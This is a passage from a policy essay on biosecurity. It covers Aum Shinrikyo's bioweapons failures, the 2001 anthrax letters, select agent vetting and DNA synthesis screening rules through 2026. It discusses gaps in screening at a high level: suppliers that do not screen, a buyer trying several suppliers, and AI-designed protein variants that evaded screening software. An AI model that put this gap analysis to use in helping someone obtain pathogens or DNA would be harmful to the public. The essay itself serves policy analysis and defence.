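Danzig and colleagues attribute much of the biological programme's failure to the cult's organisation. Because Aum had to keep its work secret, it could not advertise for a bacteriologist. A small group of leaders did most of the work themselves, and each new job went to whichever trusted follower seemed closest to qualified. Endo's expertise was in viruses, but the programme depended on bacteria, and his knowledge of those seems to have been largely theoretical. Secrecy also made failures hard to diagnose. When an attack hurt nobody, Endo blamed the spraying equipment and others blamed the bacteria, and they could hardly ask an outside expert who was right.

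The cult's hierarchy made this worse. Endo ranked high because of his religious standing and his success at raising money, so his programme survived repeated failures. Tsuchiya, who had the technical skill, was a quiet junior with almost no power. When he objected in 1994 to a colleague's method for making sarin, a superior reprimanded him and the cult used the method anyway. Leaders also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, as CNAS reported, and he demanded attacks before anything was ready.

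The police did more good than their record suggests. In autumn 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, knowing nothing about the weapons. The cult took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, according to Bleek. Some months before the subway attack, it threw away its purest sarin for fear of discovery. The approach of a real raid then led it to attack early with a poor substitute. Danzig and colleagues think a better-prepared attack would have killed many more people, but they found no sign that fear of punishment made the leaders want such weapons any less. In the expected-attacks model, policing lowered s, the chance of success, but did not change p.

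Bleek thinks the cult's bungling contributed at least as much to its failure as the difficulty of biology did, but also that the failure had more causes than were needed to produce it. If the cult had obtained a dangerous strain, it would probably have struggled to grow it. If it had grown it, it would probably have struggled to spread it. Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

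Danzig and colleagues are less reassured. The cult returned to these weapons after every interruption and corrected some of its mistakes, and Nakagawa believed it would have mass-produced sarin within a few more years. As a rule of thumb, Danzig and colleagues estimate that a conventional bomb takes days to make, a chemical weapon weeks, a biological weapon months and a nuclear weapon years. People acquire tacit knowledge through trial and error, so a patient, undisturbed group can acquire it too. The researchers would worry more about a group with help from a government, or one with many members trained in biology, than they did about Aum.

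The details are somewhat uncertain. Endo would not talk to the researchers, and Japanese rules on condemned prisoners would have prevented it anyway, so the account of his programme relies heavily on Nakagawa. Prison interviews lasted an hour at most, and the researchers could not record them. In their first edition, in 2011, they wrote that the factory had produced a little sarin, but they withdrew this claim in the second. Japan executed Asahara and several other members in 2018, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, so some of the gaps will probably never be filled.

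### The anthrax letters

The American attacker mailed anthrax letters in two batches, postmarked 18 September and 9 October 2001. The letters went to NBC News, the *New York Post* and Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy, and another probably went to a publisher in Florida. Twenty-two people caught anthrax and five of them died: a photo editor, two postal workers, a hospital employee and a 94-year-old woman. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) reports that this handful of letters contaminated 35 post offices and mailrooms, and that about 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution. One sorting centre in Washington stayed closed for more than two years.

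The notes in the envelopes were written to look like the work of Islamist terrorists. Investigators spent seven years and more than 600,000 working hours on the case and looked into over 1,000 people. For a time they concentrated on Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, but later cleared him. In 2007 they concluded from genetic tests that the spores descended from a single flask at the same institute. Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines there for more than 20 years, had created and maintained its contents.

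The rest of the case against Ivins was circumstantial. He had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing and could not explain why. His vaccine programme was in trouble, and the attacks revived it. His emails described serious psychological problems, and he gave the FBI questionable samples from the flask. In February 2010 the Justice Department announced that Ivins had planned and carried out the attacks alone. No court tested this claim, because he had killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him. He had denied involvement, and the San Mateo Daily Journal reported that his family and some friends still believed him.

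The FBI asked for an outside review of its science, which the National Research Council published as *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). The committee agreed that the FBI had identified the strain correctly and that nobody had genetically engineered it. It found that the genetic results were consistent with the FBI's account of the flask but did not prove it, partly because some of the same mutations might have arisen independently elsewhere. The link to the flask was weaker than the Justice Department had stated, and the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The committee did not review the police evidence and took no position on Ivins's guilt, so its findings are compatible with the FBI's conclusion.

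The Justice Department described Ivins as one of very few anthrax researchers in the country able to make such pure spores, and it ruled out other people with access to the flask partly because they lacked the ability. The National Research Council, however, found no scientific basis for saying what skills the sender needed, and it could not narrow the time the work took beyond a range of two or three days to several months. If the work was easier than the prosecutors thought, some of the people they excluded for lack of skill could have done it.

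The evidence about access is firmer. Scientists first isolated this strain from a dead cow in Texas in 1981, and nobody has recorded a natural outbreak of it since. The spores therefore almost certainly came from a laboratory stock, and even people who doubt the case against Ivins have good reason to think that the sender worked in a laboratory that held the strain or knew someone who did. If the FBI was right, the culprit was a trained insider whom the institute had already authorised to handle the material, whereas discussion of AI and biology focuses mostly on untrained outsiders. N, the number of people in his position, was tiny, but s was high. Laws passed after the letters tightened the checks on people with this kind of access.

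### The tacit knowledge thesis

Aum Shinrikyo, an outsider group with plenty of money, failed, while someone with access to an anthrax laboratory succeeded. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, two scholars of biological weapons programmes, would expect this. They argue that the main obstacle to making such weapons is acquiring tacit knowledge and the organisation needed to build it up and pass it on, and that published information does little to remove that obstacle. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made the case at length in a 2014 book, *Barriers to Bioweapons*.

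The best evidence comes from state programmes. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes the Soviet Union's transfer of anthrax weapon production from the Russian institute that had designed the weapon to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant received detailed written protocols and samples of the agent, but its staff could not make the weapon until a team of the designers came and worked beside them. Adapting the process to the plant took another three years of testing, for a total of five years, and the final product differed from the original. The Soviet Union had the same problem when it moved production of a smallpox weapon to a new factory.

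This is strong evidence that instructions are not enough, since the recipients were professionals who had both the documents and the agent. W. J. Frank, the weapons designer at Livermore, had said much the same about nuclear blueprints in the 1960s.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that tacit knowledge comes in several forms. Some belongs to an individual, who may not be aware of it. Some is spread across a team, so no member has all of it, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Some lies in an organisation's habits, such as whether junior staff can report a failure without getting into trouble. Secret programmes are bad at building and keeping all three, because the measures that hide them also stop people from learning from one another. Aum, where a chemist was reprimanded, fits this description well.

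The thesis is less convincing when it sets a minimum requirement for every attack. The Soviet factories had to produce a military weapon in quantity, but a terrorist can settle for much less, as Ted Taylor pointed out about crude nuclear devices. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that no one person can possess all the forms of tacit knowledge that go into a weapon. If Ivins acted alone, one person had enough of that knowledge to kill five people and close part of the postal system. He had an institute's equipment and decades of shared experience to draw on, which supports the thesis, but he wouldn't have needed a team that knew what he was doing.

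### Do kits and services replace skill?

The usual reply is that skill does not stay tacit for ever. Suppliers sell kits with ready-measured ingredients and printed instructions, so a student can do in an afternoon what once took a specialist weeks. Companies make DNA to order, so their customers don't need to know how to make it. Written protocols and videos record techniques that used to pass from supervisor to student. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls this the "de-skilling" narrative and traces it to the 1980s, with synthetic biology, DNA synthesis, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and now AI each in turn supposed to make biological weapons accessible to amateurs.

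Services pose the hardest problem for the tacit knowledge thesis. Using a kit still takes skill, but someone who buys a finished product doesn't need that skill. However, a service has a supplier who can ask questions or refuse, so services can create a control point even as they remove a barrier.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a protocol written in one laboratory rarely works unchanged in another, because the water, the equipment and the people differ. Beginners cannot tell when their instructions are wrong. Most importantly, a pathogen has to survive several further stages before it becomes a weapon. Each stage takes different skills, and a tool that helps with one may not help with the others.

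Some invented numbers show how far this goes. Suppose an attack has four stages and a novice has a 10% chance of getting through each, independently of the others. The chance of completing all four is

$$0.1^4 = 0.0001,$$

or one in 10,000. If a new kit makes one stage certain to succeed, the chance becomes one in 1,000. The sceptic can say, correctly, that nearly every attempt still fails, and the worrier can say, just as correctly, that the risk per attempt has risen tenfold. They disagree in earnest only about whether new tools will go on to the other three stages, and the Soviet cases cannot settle that. Forty years of premature warnings are a reason to distrust the next one, though not a very strong reason if the tools really are improving.

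The two sides also recommend different policies. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would rather disrupt weapons programmes than start by regulating each new technology. Export controls can force a secret programme to buy mismatched equipment from several sources and spend years making it work together. The threat of an inspection alone can make a programme stop work, or move or destroy its stocks. Aum's panic after the arrests of 1990 supports this, although such threats work only on programmes big enough to have something to dismantle.

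### How much two cases can show

After Aum's attacks, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). No known biological attack by a private group since 1995 has killed more people than the anthrax letters. This counts against the more alarming forecasts, but thirty years can easily pass without a rare event occurring.

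At Righetti's estimate of 0.15% a year without AI help, the chance of thirty years without an engineered epidemic is 96%. At his estimate of about 1% with AI help, it is $0.99^{30}$, or 74%. Even at 10% a year, the chance would be about one in 24. So the record makes very high estimates implausible but barely helps distinguish between the two moderate ones.

The record is also incomplete. Outsiders learned about Aum's biological attacks because the sarin attacks led to arrests. If the cult had given up in 1993, the biological attacks might never have come to light. Even now, nobody can say how many there were. Nakagawa told Danzig that the 1990 releases could count as 20 to 40 attacks, as a single series, or, because the liquid contained no working toxin, as none.

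Little evidence remains of other programmes. American forces in Afghanistan discovered that al-Qaida had spent several years trying to obtain the means to make biological agents. Late in its review, the National Research Council received limited information about samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly worked on anthrax. Tests of the samples for the strain used in the letters gave inconsistent results, and nobody could grow live bacteria from them. The committee thought the full data deserved a closer look.

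We can learn little from either case about attacks with a contagious disease. Botulinum poisoning does not spread from person to person, and anthrax hardly ever does, so an attacker has to expose each victim. With a contagious virus, most victims would catch it from one another, and the obstacles Aum met in producing and spreading large quantities of an agent would matter less.

It is also possible that hardly anyone has tried. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, knew of only one group that had set out to kill on a large scale with biological agents. There has been some interest since. Anders Breivik, who committed the 2011 attacks in Norway, recommended anthrax in his manifesto, though Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained any. Most people who want to kill strangers use guns or explosives, which are quicker and more reliable.

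That preference is partly due to the difficulty of biology, so a low p is not a separate reason for reassurance. Asahara put more effort into nerve gas after his biological attacks had failed. With better tools, a leader like him might have kept pursuing biological weapons, and people who never consider them now might start to.

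## Checks on people who hold pathogens or order DNA

In May 1995, two months after Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway, an Ohio laboratory worker named Larry Wayne Harris bought plague bacteria by post from the American Type Culture Collection in Maryland, the world's largest repository of microorganisms. Harris had belonged to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations. To get the bacteria delivered to his house, he used the state permit of the food-testing laboratory where he worked, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *FBI arrest two in Henderson*. He said he needed the bacteria for a book on defence against biological warfare.

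He might have got away with it if he had not phoned to ask about his shipment. The employee who took the call became suspicious and told the authorities, the Southeast Missourian's *Renegade microbiologists worry federal agents* reports. Police seized the freeze-dried bacteria before he could revive them. They also found hand-grenade triggers and homemade explosive devices, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Man Arrested Buying Bacteria Through Mail*. An Ohio health spokesman thought the immediate danger to the public had probably been minimal.

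Prosecutors then had trouble finding a crime to charge Harris with. A 1989 law punished anyone who held a germ for use as a weapon, but they would have had to prove that purpose. Owning plague bacteria was legal, which amazed the prosecutors, according to *PLA_gue Germ Terrorism* (1995), a mailing-list summary of a Washington Post story. Ohio charged him with receiving stolen property, which carried at most 18 months in jail. Federal prosecutors charged him with fraud for misusing his employer's permit. He pleaded guilty to one count, and the government dropped three others, The Cincinnati Enquirer reported. The court sentenced him to 18 months' probation and 200 hours of community service. It also ordered him to stop saying that he worked for the CIA, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*.

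### From shipments to people

Congress responded in 1996 with Section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism* traces this section directly to Harris's order. The law required the health department to list the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, now called select agents, and to regulate their transfer. From April 1997, any laboratory that sent or received a select agent had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and document each shipment.

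This closed the route Harris had used but little else. A laboratory that already had plague and never shipped any did not have to tell anyone, and the government did not check the people who worked there. The law professor Barry Kellman (2001) was still discussing whether the United States should license the possession of pathogens, using Harris as an example.

In 1998 the FBI arrested Harris again, near Las Vegas, after he told an informant that he was carrying enough military-grade anthrax to wipe out the city. Prosecutors dropped the charges because the material was a vaccine, though the Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Case Accusations Against 2 Men Dropped* noted that he still faced a hearing for breaking his probation. In November 2001, he told Robertson and Schlesinger (2001), for *Microbes were mail-ordered*, that buying plague by post "was easy, and it's still easy."

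By then the anthrax letters had changed the politics. The USA PATRIOT Act, which President Bush signed on 26 October 2001, made it a crime to hold a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose could justify. Prosecutors no longer had to prove that the owner planned an attack. The Act also barred "restricted persons" from having select agents at all. These included:

- people under indictment for, or convicted of, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
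- fugitives and unlawful users of drugs
- people whom a court had committed to a mental institution
- people in the country illegally, and most nationals of states that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism
- people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces

The categories resemble those in American gun law and are attractive for the same reason, that a clerk with a database can apply them. But they are a crude way to predict who might start an epidemic.

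In June 2002 the Bioterrorism Act filled the gap left by Section 511. It required anyone who possessed, used or transferred a select agent to register, and everyone with access to pass a government check. Possessing a select agent without registering carried a penalty of up to five years in prison.

### What a laboratory and a worker must do

The CDC runs the current system with the Department of Agriculture, which covers threats to crops and livestock. A laboratory that wants to study plague goes through roughly the following steps.

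1. It appoints a responsible official, who answers to the government for compliance, and applies to register. The application names the agents, the rooms, the people and the purpose of the work.
2. The FBI checks the responsible official and, at many private institutions, the owners.
3. The laboratory writes plans for security, safety and emergencies, and government inspectors visit. A registration lasts at most three years.
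4. Each worker who will have access sends the FBI a form and fingerprints. The FBI searches criminal, immigration, terrorism and other records for the prohibited categories, and the CDC or the Department of Agriculture then grants or refuses access. The worker has to repeat the check at least every three years.
5. The laboratory trains the worker, and keeps records of who enters and of what is in the freezers.
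6. To obtain a sample, the laboratory needs government approval for that particular transfer before the supplier ships anything. It must report any theft, loss or release immediately.

After 2010, the government added further requirements for the agents it considers most dangerous, called Tier 1. The institution itself must assess whether a worker is suitable before granting access, keep assessing the worker afterwards, and give colleagues a way to report concerns.

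Harris would fail at several of these steps today. The last is probably the most important, because the supplier has to hear from the government as well as from the customer. The sellers of radioactive gauges who accepted forged licences from Government Accountability Office investigators had no such duty. But registration does not stop a person who never deals with a supplier, and most select agents also occur in nature.

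### What vetting can find in an insider

The FBI's check is good at finding convictions, arrest warrants and false identities. But a scientist with a clean record and a grievance will pass, and so will one who becomes dangerous a year after the check. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, kept his access for several years under the 2002 rules.

Suitability assessments are meant to catch what databases miss, such as drinking, threats or a sudden change in behaviour. But would-be attackers are so rare that even an accurate assessment would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose that 10,000 people have access to select agents, one of them is planning an attack, and an assessment catches 80% of would-be attackers while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. That would be excellent for a psychological test, yet it would flag about 500 harmless people and have a one-in-five chance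 of missing the attacker. Suspending everyone flagged would remove about a twentieth of the workforce, but if nobody were suspended, the assessment would only produce a list of names.

With this kind of problem in mind, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended in 2009 against a formal national reliability programme for such workers. It found little evidence that these programmes could predict which workers would become a threat, and preferred to encourage a culture in which colleagues notice problems and speak up. The government still introduced suitability assessments for Tier 1 agents. Both measures rely, probably rightly, on people who know the worker. In Harris's case too, the check that worked was an employee's suspicion about a telephone call.

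Some physical measures rely less on anyone's judgement. Forbidding people to work alone with a dangerous agent, or having someone other than the owner count the vials, makes an attempt at theft or misuse less likely to succeed, whatever the worker's state of mind. Counting is less useful for bacteria than for plutonium, because bacteria reproduce. Someone can take a trace of a culture and grow more elsewhere without removing a vial.

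### The cost to research

The government soon showed that it would enforce the new rules. In January 2003, Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, told his university that vials of plague bacteria were missing. FBI agents came to Lubbock, and television soon showed him in handcuffs. The first indictment had 15 counts, including smuggling, lying to federal agents and tax fraud, according to Brickley's *Of Cuffs and Custodians*. A jury acquitted him of most of the plague charges but convicted him of others, largely over money from research contracts, and he went to prison for two years. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in May 2006. By then his supporters, including the Nobel laureate Peter Agre, were hoping for a presidential pardon, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Case of Thomas Butler*.

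Many researchers predicted that colleagues would destroy their collections and leave the field. In a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Dias and colleagues tested this by comparing the published literature on anthrax and the Ebola virus, both select agents, before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002. For part of the analysis, their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that is not a select agent.

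Most of their indicators rose after 2002. More papers appeared each year, more people wrote them, more newcomers entered the field, and more institutions took part and collaborated. Work did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeper laboratories, as some had feared it would. American scientists published more with foreign colleagues on Ebola, but less on anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. Authors also entered and left the field faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research.

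The number of select agent papers per million dollars of research funding fell to between a half and a fifth of its earlier level. If papers are a fair measure of output, select agent research had become two to five times as expensive.

It is hard to say how much of this the rules caused. Spending on biodefence rose enormously after the anthrax letters, and a large influx of money usually buys less per dollar than a small one. Some of it paid for secure buildings and vaccine development, which produce few papers, and papers can take years to appear. The study also covers only two agents, and a count of papers leaves out experiments that nobody proposed because of the paperwork. The laws plainly did not stop research in the field. They probably made it less efficient, because they require guards, inspections and waiting, but the twofold to fivefold figure combines the effects of the laws and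 the funding boom.

### How a supplier screens an order for DNA

All of these rules depend on a pathogen coming from an existing stock. Since the early 2000s, scientists have also been able to build some viruses from their published genetic sequences, using DNA that companies make to order. A customer types a sequence of DNA's four chemical letters into a website and receives the molecule by post. Access can be controlled at this step because the company sees both the sequence and the customer.

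For the sequence check in the 2024 US framework, software compares each stretch of 200 nucleotides (DNA letters) in an order with a database of sequences from known organisms (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). If the best match is a select agent, the stretch is a "sequence of concern". For orders from abroad, the company also uses the list of organisms under export control. The software also checks the protein that the DNA would produce, since different DNA sequences can encode the same protein.

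The rule exempts any sequence that also occurs, letter for letter, in an unregulated organism. Without this exemption, companies would have to investigate many false alarms, because a dangerous bacterium shares most of the genes for its basic functions with harmless relatives. Screening shorter stretches of DNA catches smaller pieces of a pathogen but also produces more chance resemblances, each of which someone has to review.

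To screen a customer, the company first confirms that the buyer exists and belongs to the institution named on the order. If the software has flagged a sequence, the company also asks what the customer wants it for and whether they have the laboratory and permissions to handle it. If the answers are plausible, the company fills the order. Otherwise it refuses, keeps a record, and may report the matter to the FBI. Flagged orders usually come from legitimate scientists, since people who study dangerous viruses have to order parts of them.

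### Why companies began to check

In 2005 American scientists announced that they had reconstructed the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. In June 2006 *The Guardian* reported that one of its journalists had bought a short piece of smallpox DNA from a British company, which posted it to a private address in London without knowing what it was. The piece was harmless and contained 78 of the roughly 185,000 letters in the virus's DNA.

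That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the government focus on DNA orders (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). Companies had their own reason to act, since none wanted to be the one that supplied a terrorist. In 2009 the largest companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed on a common screening method. This made it harder for a customer refused by one company to buy from another.

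The 2009 draft of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* named its target as "individuals with ill intent". The final version of October 2010 was voluntary and covered only double-stranded DNA, the form in which companies supply whole genes.

In 2017 it became public that David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, had made horsepox from mail-order DNA at a cost of about $100,000. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that isn't known to be dangerous to people. A World Health Organization committee noted that the work had not needed exceptional knowledge, large funds or much time. But Evans's group had worked on this family of viruses for many years, so people who think tacit knowledge matters would give little weight to the committee's remark about skill. No check had failed, since a respected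 laboratory had placed a legal order for a legitimate project. Critics objected that such a project showed others what could be done, which is a different problem from who can buy DNA.

HHS (2023) rewrote the guidance thirteen years after the first version. It extended the guidance to RNA and other products, and asked companies to look for any sequence known to make an organism more harmful, whether or not the organism was on a list. Screening was still voluntary. The White House science office (OSTP) first tied it to funding in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), issued under President Biden's executive order on AI. Scientists with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, this requirement would start in April 2025, and a second stage in October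 2026 would cut the length of the stretches to be screened from 200 letters to 50.

Neither stage went as planned. Mehta and Hopkins note that President Trump's revocation of the AI order put the framework's standing in doubt. On 5 May 2025 he signed Executive Order 14292, which required the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the office took 18 months.

### What tests of the system found

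In October 2023, while screening in the United States was still voluntary, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ordered disguised pieces of a dangerous virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's approval. Screening was supposed to stop such orders, but 36 of the suppliers (95%) sent the pieces. The team published the result in 2024 without the details needed to repeat the test.

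US law did not forbid the sale of these pieces, and a buyer would have needed considerable skill to make a virus from them. The test also judged suppliers by what a careful company would notice, which is a stricter standard than the guidance set. Still, the MIT team got its DNA from almost every supplier it tried, including companies that said they screened orders, so having a screening policy was very weak evidence that the screening worked.

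The second test was of the screening software. AI tools can now design a protein that does the same job as a natural one but has a quite different sequence, and a program that looks for resemblance to known sequences may not recognise it. Researchers from Microsoft and several other organisations reported in *Science* in October 2025 that they had used such tools to design, on a computer, more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, and had run them through four screening programs. Some of the programs missed many of them.

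The team told the developers and the US government, and kept the finding confidential for months while the developers wrote fixes, much as security researchers do with a flaw in a web browser. After the upgrades, the programs detected on average about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so "likely to work" is a computer's estimate, and some of the roughly 3% that the programs missed would probably not have worked. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, now holds the sensitive data and decides which researchers may see it, a form of managed access.

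The two results are more compatible than they seem, because the Microsoft study measured how well good software can perform, while the MIT study measured what suppliers actually shipped, which depends on their staff and incentives as well as their software. Better software does not help if a supplier doesn't run any, or if a clerk accepts the customer's explanation.

Design tools could also mark their own designs. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, which Google DeepMind has used to show that a tool can put a hidden watermark in the proteins it designs without spoiling them. A supplier could then recognise where a design came from. This would reassure suppliers about honest customers but do less about dishonest ones, who could use a design tool without a watermark.

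### The position in late 2026

The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which replaces the 2024 framework, came out on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the policy requires anyone with federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 letters or more, verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

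Several provisions seem to respond to the MIT test. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards, approve the screening programs and send its own test orders, whereas the old framework let suppliers vouch for themselves. Approved programs will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New synthesisers must not run any job that an approved program has not authorised. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

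Reactions were favourable, with reservations. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed to the many synthesisers already in use, which manufacturers are only encouraged to buy back.

The larger weakness is that the policy applies only to customers with federal funding. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA have such funding, but a lone attacker probably would not. The policy can stop such a person only if suppliers that must screen orders from funded customers choose to screen all orders. Many probably will, because running one procedure is easier than running two, but NTI points out that a supplier with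 only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

Some invented numbers show why the few that don't screen matter so much. Suppose that four suppliers in five screen, and that these catch nine dangerous orders in ten. An order sent to a supplier at random gets through with a chance of

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.28.$$

If a refusal has no consequences and the buyer can try three suppliers, the chance that at least one delivers is $1 - 0.72^3$, or about 63%. If the first refusal brings a visit from the FBI, the chance stays close to 28%. If the buyer knows which suppliers do not screen, it is 100%.

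This is presumably why Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), who work for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, want policies and disclosures to leave a bad actor unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, they also aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Keeping bad actors uncertain is hard to reconcile with public accountability, because a regulator that publishes its test results by company also shows them which suppliers to try.

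Only Congress can require every American supplier to screen. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bipartisan bill to do so, S. 3741, in January 2026, and the House has its own, H.R. 10197. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter published in June and signed by scientists, security experts and former White House officials, supports legislation for the whole market. Large synthesis companies do too, partly out of self-interest, because rivals that skip the checks can undercut them. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such rules can favour large firms, which find compliance easier. Neither bill had become law by mid-November, and NTI was urging Congress to merge them and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027.

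Britain published voluntary guidance for DNA suppliers in October 2024. It asks them to verify every customer's identity and have customers update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. For some organisms, customers also have to prove a legal right to the sequence. In August 2026, the government was planning tighter controls on the use of AI in gene-making technology, according to Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026).

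The European Union may end up with the strictest rules. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. Cost should not be a major obstacle for small suppliers, since *Closing the implementation gap* notes that free, open-source screening software exists.

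DNA crosses borders easily, so a buyer refused in one country might try a supplier in another. Mehta and Hopkins think the American market limits this problem because it accounts for 30 to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign companies that want to sell there will have to screen. China has no national screening rule, but its largest suppliers, including BGI, have joined the industry consortium. The argument is reasonable for large companies, but it doesn't cover small foreign suppliers with no American customers, and a refused buyer would need only one of them.

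### Amateur biologists and the FBI

The checks on holding pathogens and on ordering DNA were both designed for people who work at institutions. A registered laboratory has a responsible official, and a DNA supplier is comfortable with a customer who has a university address. People who do biology as a hobby have neither.

The government's early dealings with them went badly. In 2004 police came to the home of Steven Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo whose wife had just died. They saw laboratory equipment and called the FBI. Kurtz used bacteria in exhibitions about biotechnology, and the geneticist Robert Ferrell had obtained two common species for him (Katsnelson, *Geneticist pleads guilty to misdemeanor in "art bioterror" case*). Prosecutors found no bioterrorism and instead charged both men with mail and wire fraud, on counts that each carried up to 20 years in prison (Miller, *Prof to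 be arraigned today*). They had used the same kind of charge against Harris, who had bought plague bacteria. Ferrell pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in 2007, and a judge threw out the case against Kurtz the next year.

By then amateur biology was becoming organised. Enthusiasts in Boston founded a network called DIYbio in 2008, and community laboratories followed, where members pay a fee to share equipment and training. Most of their work is at the level of a good school laboratory. The FBI was friendlier to them than it had been to Kurtz. Its agents visited the laboratories, sponsored a large student competition in genetic engineering, and in 2012 brought amateurs from several countries to a meeting in California. They wanted hobbyists to know a local agent by name and to call if a newcomer asked strange questions. In return, the agent could reassure local police who mistook a hobbyist's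 equipment, such as a centrifuge in a garage, for a bomb.

This outreach costs little and leaves people free to experiment. It also draws on what members of a small laboratory know about one another's projects, which no database contains. Some amateurs reasonably disliked it, because a friendly agent who asks about fellow members is also recruiting informants. It can also miss people who avoid the community laboratory and work at home, whether they are planning something terrible or are merely secretive. Nobody knows how many plots the outreach has prevented, and the number may well be zero, since few people seem to have tried.

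AI may change who does this kind of work. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman, August 2026) argues that policy has focused too much on malice and too little on accidents. AI lets more people attempt more ambitious experiments. Some of them will be hobbyists, poorly funded laboratories and other newcomers who handle dangerous material at the edge of the normal rules or outside them. Sudarshan and Hersman call these newcomers, whose intentions are harmless or unclear, "gray zone" actors.

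Bioterrorism stays rare as long as hardly anyone wants to commit it, but accidents can happen without intent. If the number of inexperienced people working with a pathogen rises a hundredfold and each is as careless as before, accidents also rise a hundredfold. Most would hurt only the person handling the pathogen, and only a contagious one could cause an epidemic.

Sudarshan and Hersman propose requiring people to hold a safety certificate before they can use AI models with high-risk biological abilities. This would add a check on competence to the identity checks that AI companies have begun to make on some users. They also want a central register of accidents and near misses, physical containment standards for autonomous laboratories, and insurers and funders to pay attention to safety. Certificates would serve a similar purpose for hobbyists as registration does for laboratories that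 hold plague, and would make unsupervised work easier to notice. But they could just as easily push hobbyists away from community laboratories and hosted models, where somebody might have seen what they were doing. The effect would depend largely on whether an amateur with a few hundred dollars and no university affiliation could get a certificate.

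## The bird flu papers of 2011 and the control of dangerous research

Registration and DNA screening control who can obtain a known pathogen. They do little to stop scientists from making a pathogen more dangerous and publishing the method in a journal. Controlling that means limiting which experiments scientists do or what they publish.

Biologists set limits on their own work in February 1975, when about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, to discuss recombinant DNA, then a new technique for putting DNA from one organism into another. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) recounts that scientists had called for a pause in such work until they had assessed the risks and written strict safety guidelines. The participants agreed to resume most experiments, with tighter containment for the more dangerous ones. The National Institutes of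 Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines the following year. They have lasted half a century, though NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy covering all biohazards.

Conditions in 1975 made agreement fairly easy. Few laboratories could do the work, and industry had hardly begun to invest in it. Most of the scientists depended on public grants, so NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding money. They worried mainly about accidents, which containment can prevent. The organisers left deliberate misuse off the agenda, along with the ethics of altering human genes. But containment cannot stop someone from using a published method to kill people, and in 2011 biologists quarrelled over that danger.

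### Two papers about ferrets

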